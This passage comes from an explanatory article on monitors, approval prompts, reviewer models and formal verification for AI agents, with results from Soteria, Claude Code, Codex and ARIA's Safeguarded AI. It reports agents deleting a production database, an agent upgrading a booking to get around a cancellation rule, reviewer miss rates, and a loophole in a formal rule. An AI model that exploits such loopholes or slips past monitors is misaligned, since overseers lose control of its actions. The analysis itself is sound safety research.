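He and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

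| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success without a violation | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With the monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verification alone improved conformance only slightly because nothing forced the agent to follow the verified plan; the guarantee came from the monitor. The experiment didn't test the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan helped agents recover from blocks. Agent-C reached 100 percent conformance on similar tasks without a plan.

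The size of Soteria's advantage is also uncertain, because the main results come from one run per task. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks, with three planning retries instead of eight, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded without a violation 50.8 percent of the time with Soteria and 48.0 percent with AgentSpec, a difference that could be due to chance. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed fewer tasks with Soteria than without a guard. Whether that is a loss depends on how much the broken rules mattered, and some were only good working habits, such as listing a folder before writing a file.

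Soteria's conformance is also relative to formulas that people had to check. A model drafted the formulas, and the researchers spent a few hours per benchmark comparing them with the policy clause by clause. They corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results.

Even the final rules leave a gap. One unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He et al. say the policy doesn't permit this workaround. But their formula accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed as business class, so an agent could satisfy it by looking up the reservation again after the upgrade, as long as none of its flights had been flown.

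Soteria raises the cost of some tasks and lowers the cost of others. An airline conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.80 on average with Soteria and $0.32 without a guard, because the model writes a new plan at each turn. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and its cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43 with Soteria.

### Guaranteeing a follow-up

A plan can include duties that a blocking monitor can't enforce. One Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read every file back after writing it:

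∀w : Write. ∃r : Read. w ≺ r ∧ r.path = w.path

As with the rule about eventual receipts, a monitor never has grounds to refuse a call under this one. But Soteria accepts only plans without loops, so every path ends. The verifier can therefore reject a plan if any path ends before each file has been read back.

The proof guarantees the follow-up only if the agent follows the plan to the end. If the agent leaves the plan or stops early, Soteria can report the missing read when the run ends but can't undo the write. Strict mode reduces this risk by prompting the agent to continue until it reaches one of the plan's end states, though it can't fix a broken tool.

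### Asking a person

A monitor can enforce "no deletion without approval" exactly, but the protection then depends on the person's judgement. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this doesn't prove carelessness. To test users' judgement, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

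The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was making auto mode the default. But other research points the same way. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that among reviewers of agent-written code whose approval rate changed noticeably over time, 65 percent became more likely to approve.

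Approval prompts may also lack the information people need to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

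Letting people set rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people who don't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested.

| Who decides | Unrequested actions blocked |
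|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 59.6% |
| A model approves some actions and refers the rest to the user | 53.9% |
| The user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action | 39.6% |

People who could set rules chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases, so they had to make most decisions later, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. In the second group, the model referred all seven actions to the users, who approved them 46 percent of the time. If the model had refused instead, it would have blocked all seven, including those users wanted to approve. Some approvals probably reflected real preferences, since most participants were happy for the assistant to call the airport about their flight.

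People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because it is poor rather than unsafe, but they are at least evaluating it. An approval should cover only what the person saw. In LeanGuard, an approval applies to one exact call and expires after a single use.

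### Sandboxes and model approval

Companies can reduce the number of approval requests by running the agent in a sandbox where most actions are harmless. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex normally has no network access and, on a user's own machine, can usually change only the current workspace. It needs approval to exceed these limits.

Since April 2026, a second model has been able to give that approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval, but the second model approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

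The companies have published these error rates for their reviewing models:

| System and test | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Code: ordinary tool calls wrongly blocked (10,000 calls) | 0.4% |
| Claude Code: real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, missed (52 cases) | 17% |
| Claude Code: artificial attempts to send out data, missed (1,000 cases) | 5.7% |
| Codex: artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions, missed | 9.7% |
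| Codex: artificial prompt injections, missed | 0.7% |

The tests differ too much to compare the products. With only 52 cases, the 17 percent figure is compatible with a true rate of about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode, and the share of attacks it missed in tests with the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12 to 7 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from the classifier's input so that they can't lead it to approve a dangerous command.

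Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Trębacz and colleagues found that attackers could mislead Codex's reviewer, and they note that it never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

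## Can a formal rule cover harm beyond the agent's own tool calls?

The rules so far concern things a monitor can inspect, such as commands, files and messages. People usually care more about the consequences. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, for example, it harmed people waiting to collect rental cars. The rule "no customer is left stranded" would prohibit this harm directly, but no tool call contains that event. To enforce the rule, a monitor would have to predict the consequences of each call before allowing it, which requires a model of the world outside the computer.

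### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs for this purpose. Each design has three parts:

- A world model predicts what the AI's actions will do. For each state and action, it gives the probabilities of what might happen next, or a set of possible probabilities if the designers don't know them exactly.
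- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It might require the chance of injuring anyone in a year to stay below one in a million.
- A verifier works out whether the AI meets the specification in the world model, and produces evidence that others can check, ideally a proof.

A formal rule about harm beyond the agent's own tool calls depends on a model of the world, as a shield does, but this model may have to include people, living cells or the economy. The airline rule needs no such model because it refers only to the agent's calls and their results. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can check only rules that relate a system's inputs to its outputs, as the airline rule does.

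They rank possible versions of each part by how much safety each would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret to a model proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete description of everything people might want. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the airline rule, are at level 3 of 7.

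*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes a stronger proposal, which is to build safety checks into hardware. Computer chips would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and drones and DNA synthesis machines would act only when given a proof. In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. Proof requirements could stop them at every stage. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy. One existing checker has only 300 lines of code, so people can examine all of it, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

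Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only mathematical proof of safety can guarantee control of very capable AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property with no proof can be violated in some way, and a powerful AI may find that way.

The argument works for a machine with a complete formal description. But a system can be safe even if nobody has proved it yet, and a proof about the description doesn't apply to a physical machine that differs from it.

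### Does a proof about a model tell us about the world?

The main objection in Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is this gap between what can be proved about software and what happens in the physical world. Dickson's example is the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that software bugs would not make the computer fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself, or whether a faulty transistor might stop the computer. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

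In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality, and would rather examine specific threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also suggest including the chance of error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

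(1 − ε)ⁿ

| Chance that the model is wrong at each step | Guarantee over 100 steps | Guarantee over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

This answers the complaint that no proof about the physical world can be certain, since the guarantee no longer claims certainty. The guarantee still requires someone to know ε. Tests can estimate it for familiar conditions, but an attacker will look for conditions in which the model is wrong. Dickson also points out that some harms require a very small bound. A DNA machine that produced a dangerous pathogen 1 percent of the time would still be too dangerous.

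A learned model that predicts well can still lead to unsafe decisions, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the evaluation of plans (Yu, 2026, *Towards Safe World Models*). *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn simplified models that software can analyse formally, where the error introduced by simplifying can be measured. Knowing that error would help an engineer decide how much margin to leave, but the proposal is still mostly a research plan.

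### Bounds in place of exact predictions

Dickson argues that many serious threats are too complicated to model. To predict how a new virus affects people, researchers would have to simulate whole human bodies for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need detailed starting data. A Google team spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

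Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof if that bound holds. The cleaning robot's shield used a similar bound, namely that each step takes one or two units of charge.

For the virus, Ammann suggests comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. The model then only has to cover a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. Current methods still can't do this, but it is a good reply to the claim that a proof would require simulating a whole body from complete data.

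However, the narrower test misses some harms. Dickson mentions that someone could use gene editing to put a dangerous sequence directly into a cell. The test is also too strict because, as Ammann acknowledges, it would rule out some helpful gene therapies.

Omohundro gives a different answer in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe, and the proof would have to show only that the machine can't make anything else. That is far more feasible, but it proves that the machine enforces an allowlist with default deny, not that its output is harmless, so a dangerous sequence the board listed by mistake would get through. The 2023 proposal was more ambitious because it also included design software that would produce only molecules proved safe for humans.

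People are even harder to model than viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could include a set of possible human behaviours, without predicting which will occur. This can work for a self-driving car, because there is a limit to how fast a pedestrian can run. It works badly for an agent that sends emails, because a verifier that considers every possible response has to reject every email, just as a worst-case shield would forbid every shell command.

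Ammann accepts this limitation. The approach suits fields with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but Ammann doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots because natural language is too open. Ammann therefore concedes one of Dickson's strongest examples, misinformation, where whoever writes the model can't know whose minds to include and even a genuine photograph can mislead people. The approach also leaves out much of what a general-purpose assistant does.

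Dickson expects guarantees to cover short periods at best. Ammann replies that a short period can be enough if a simple backup controller is ready to take over. The verifier then only has to show that, for the next two steps or so, the backup could still bring the system to safety. A self-driving car's backup, for example, might pull over and stop. This reply works when the system can still reach a safe state, but no such state exists once an email has been sent.

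The designers would also check during operation whether the world fits the model, as ModelPlex does. This check is useful because the guarantee holds only if it does, though one critic objected in the comments that a real guarantee would make the check pointless.

Dickson's last objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a machine matches the one described in the proof. A chip could contain a defect or a hidden backdoor, and users of an online service can't inspect the hardware. Ammann proposes cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but they still require someone to trust or inspect the hardware, and Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list provably detecting every physical attack as an unsolved problem.

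### Where Safeguarded AI stands

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple founded. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a competition to fund a team developing specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. In the programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann adds that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the competition to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international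 agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also dropped a planned funding round for applications in the physical world but let existing projects finish. One of those projects examines how AI could make the supply of medicines more reliable. By December 2026, Ammann was running the programme, and its main applications were eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. The programme ends in 2027.

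ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they don't show that physical modelling failed. But the programme has moved to an area where Dickson's objections are weakest, because software's code describes its behaviour far more completely than any model describes a human body. Verified software components also withstood sustained attempts to hack real vehicles, including a helicopter with a crew, in an earlier American military programme. No comparable demonstration exists for a rule such as "no one is injured" in an open environment.

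Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications. Dalrymple's experience supports the prediction about proofs. The prediction about models and specifications is still unsettled, and Ammann's thesis leaves open how quickly these methods can spread beyond cybersecurity.

### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model wouldn't tell the verifier which outcomes are harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition based on causal models, which describe how outcomes would change if someone acted differently. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility that represents what is normal. Leaving aside some details about causation, an action causes harm if

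utility(actual outcome) < default utility

and a different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose an airline cancels a flight and its agent has to rebook a passenger. A flight that arrives on time is still available. The table shows how the verdict depends on the default:

| What the agent does | Utility | Harmful if the default is 0.8? | Harmful if the default is 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
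| Books a flight that arrives on time | 0.9 | No | No |
| Books a flight that arrives the next day | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Gives only a refund | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |

If the on-time flight were full, booking the next day's flight would not count as harm under either default, because the agent had nothing better to offer. That seems right, but the passenger and the airline would probably choose different defaults, and the definition doesn't specify which is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition only a starting point and acknowledge that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model.

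A designer could have the rule limit something easier to measure than harm, such as the number of complaints. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such substitutes tend to fail once a capable system optimises for them. An agent might reduce complaints by making the complaint form hard to find.

The problem is much smaller in some fields. Engineers can specify that a car must not hit anyone even though they have no formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian. "Never give harmful advice" is much harder to specify because whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything in the user's life.

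### Limiting side effects

Instead of defining harm, a designer could try to limit side effects of every kind. A rule such as "do nothing irreversible" might then prevent harms that nobody thought to list. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, developed a way to measure such effects. It starts with how easily an agent in state x could reach another state s:

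R(x; s) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any strategy can achieve

N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes slower routes count for less. If the agent can't reach s, R is 0. With γ = 1, R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching s.

The penalty compares x with a baseline state b and averages the losses over the set S of all states:

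penalty(x) = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

In reinforcement learning, a designer subtracts this penalty from the agent's reward. A monitor could instead enforce the invariant that the penalty stays below a fixed limit.

For example, an agent might look after a database and its backup. In one step it can delete either copy, or recreate a missing copy from the other. Of the four possible states, the baseline is the one in which both copies exist.

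| State after the agent acts | States it can still reach | Penalty, γ = 1 | Penalty, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies exist | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the backup exists | 4 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Only the database exists | 4 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Neither copy exists | 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

A limit of 0.1 would let the agent delete either copy but not both, although the formula has no terms for databases or backups. A monitor could apply the same limit to any other system with a known set of states.

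But the measure gives every lost state equal weight. Suppose the agent also has two routine emails to send. Each is either sent or unsent, so there are now 16 states. With γ = 1, sending both emails makes 12 of them unreachable, because nobody can unsend an email. Destroying both copies of the data also makes 12 unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75 in both cases. Any limit strict enough to prevent that data loss therefore also forbids sending the second email.

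The designer could give the database states more weight, but that means deciding again which effects matter. The measure can also be too lenient. If the agent deletes the database and leaves it offline all day, the penalty stays at 0.05 because the agent could still restore it, even if customers are stranded. The formula also counts only losses, so it doesn't penalize the agent for gaining new powers, such as by obtaining an administrator's password. Attainable utility preservation, a related measure by Turner and colleagues, counts both gains and losses in the agent's ability to achieve other goals.

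### Compared with what?

Any measure of side effects needs a baseline. In the definition of harm, the default utility is the baseline. Ammann's programme thesis mentions limiting the probability of harm relative to a world in which the system does nothing. For relative reachability, the designer could use the state at the start of the run, the state that would exist by now if the agent had never acted, or the state that would result from skipping only the latest action.

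Three cases show how much the choice matters:

- A customer permanently deletes their own account while the agent is working.
- A database is due for automatic deletion at midnight. The user asks the agent to save it, and the agent cancels the deletion. The next day, the agent deletes the database itself.
- The agent installs a script that will delete a database tomorrow.

The table shows when each baseline would count the loss against the agent, assuming the monitor compares only present states and does not forecast.

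| Baseline | Customer deletes an account | Agent deletes the database it saved | Agent's script deletes a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at the start | Counts | Counts | Counts only after the script runs |
| Agent never acted | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts only after the script runs |
| Agent skips the latest action | Doesn't count | Counts | Never counts |

The first baseline is too strict because it penalizes the agent for other people's decisions. If a customer closed an account, a monitor that enforced a limit on the penalty might have to block all the agent's later work. A learning agent could also earn more reward by preventing customers from leaving.

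Comparing against a world where the agent never acted removes that problem but is too weak in the second case. Without the agent, the database would have disappeared at midnight, so deleting it the next day only restores the baseline. With γ below 1, the agent even incurs a small penalty while it leaves the database intact. This baseline also becomes harder to calculate over time, since an employee might have stepped in if the agent had done nothing all week.

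The third baseline handles both of those cases correctly but misses the script. Installing the script changes nothing immediately, and when it runs the next day, skipping the agent's latest action would make no difference. A monitor would have to forecast the script's effects to catch it in time, and Hempel and colleagues' malicious hook poses the same difficulty.

A company can still apply the idea where it knows what its tools do. It can allow an agent to delete a database only after another system confirms that a working copy exists elsewhere, or it can delay every deletion by 48 hours, as Railway now does. An ordinary monitor can enforce either rule because both refer only to tool calls and their results.
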